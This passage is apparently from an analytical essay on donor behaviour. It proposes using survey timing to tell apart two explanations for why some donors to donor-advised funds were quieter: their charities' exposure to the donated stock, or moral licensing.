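Timing would help separate the possible causes. Once a donor-advised fund has sold the shares, donors no longer need to protect the share price for their charities' sake, but they might still feel they had done their part. If the earlier group were quieter in a survey this winter but spoke out as much as the other group after their funds had sold, the charities' exposure to the stock would be the likelier explanation. If they stayed quieter, moral licensing would deserve more attention than the experiments so far justify.
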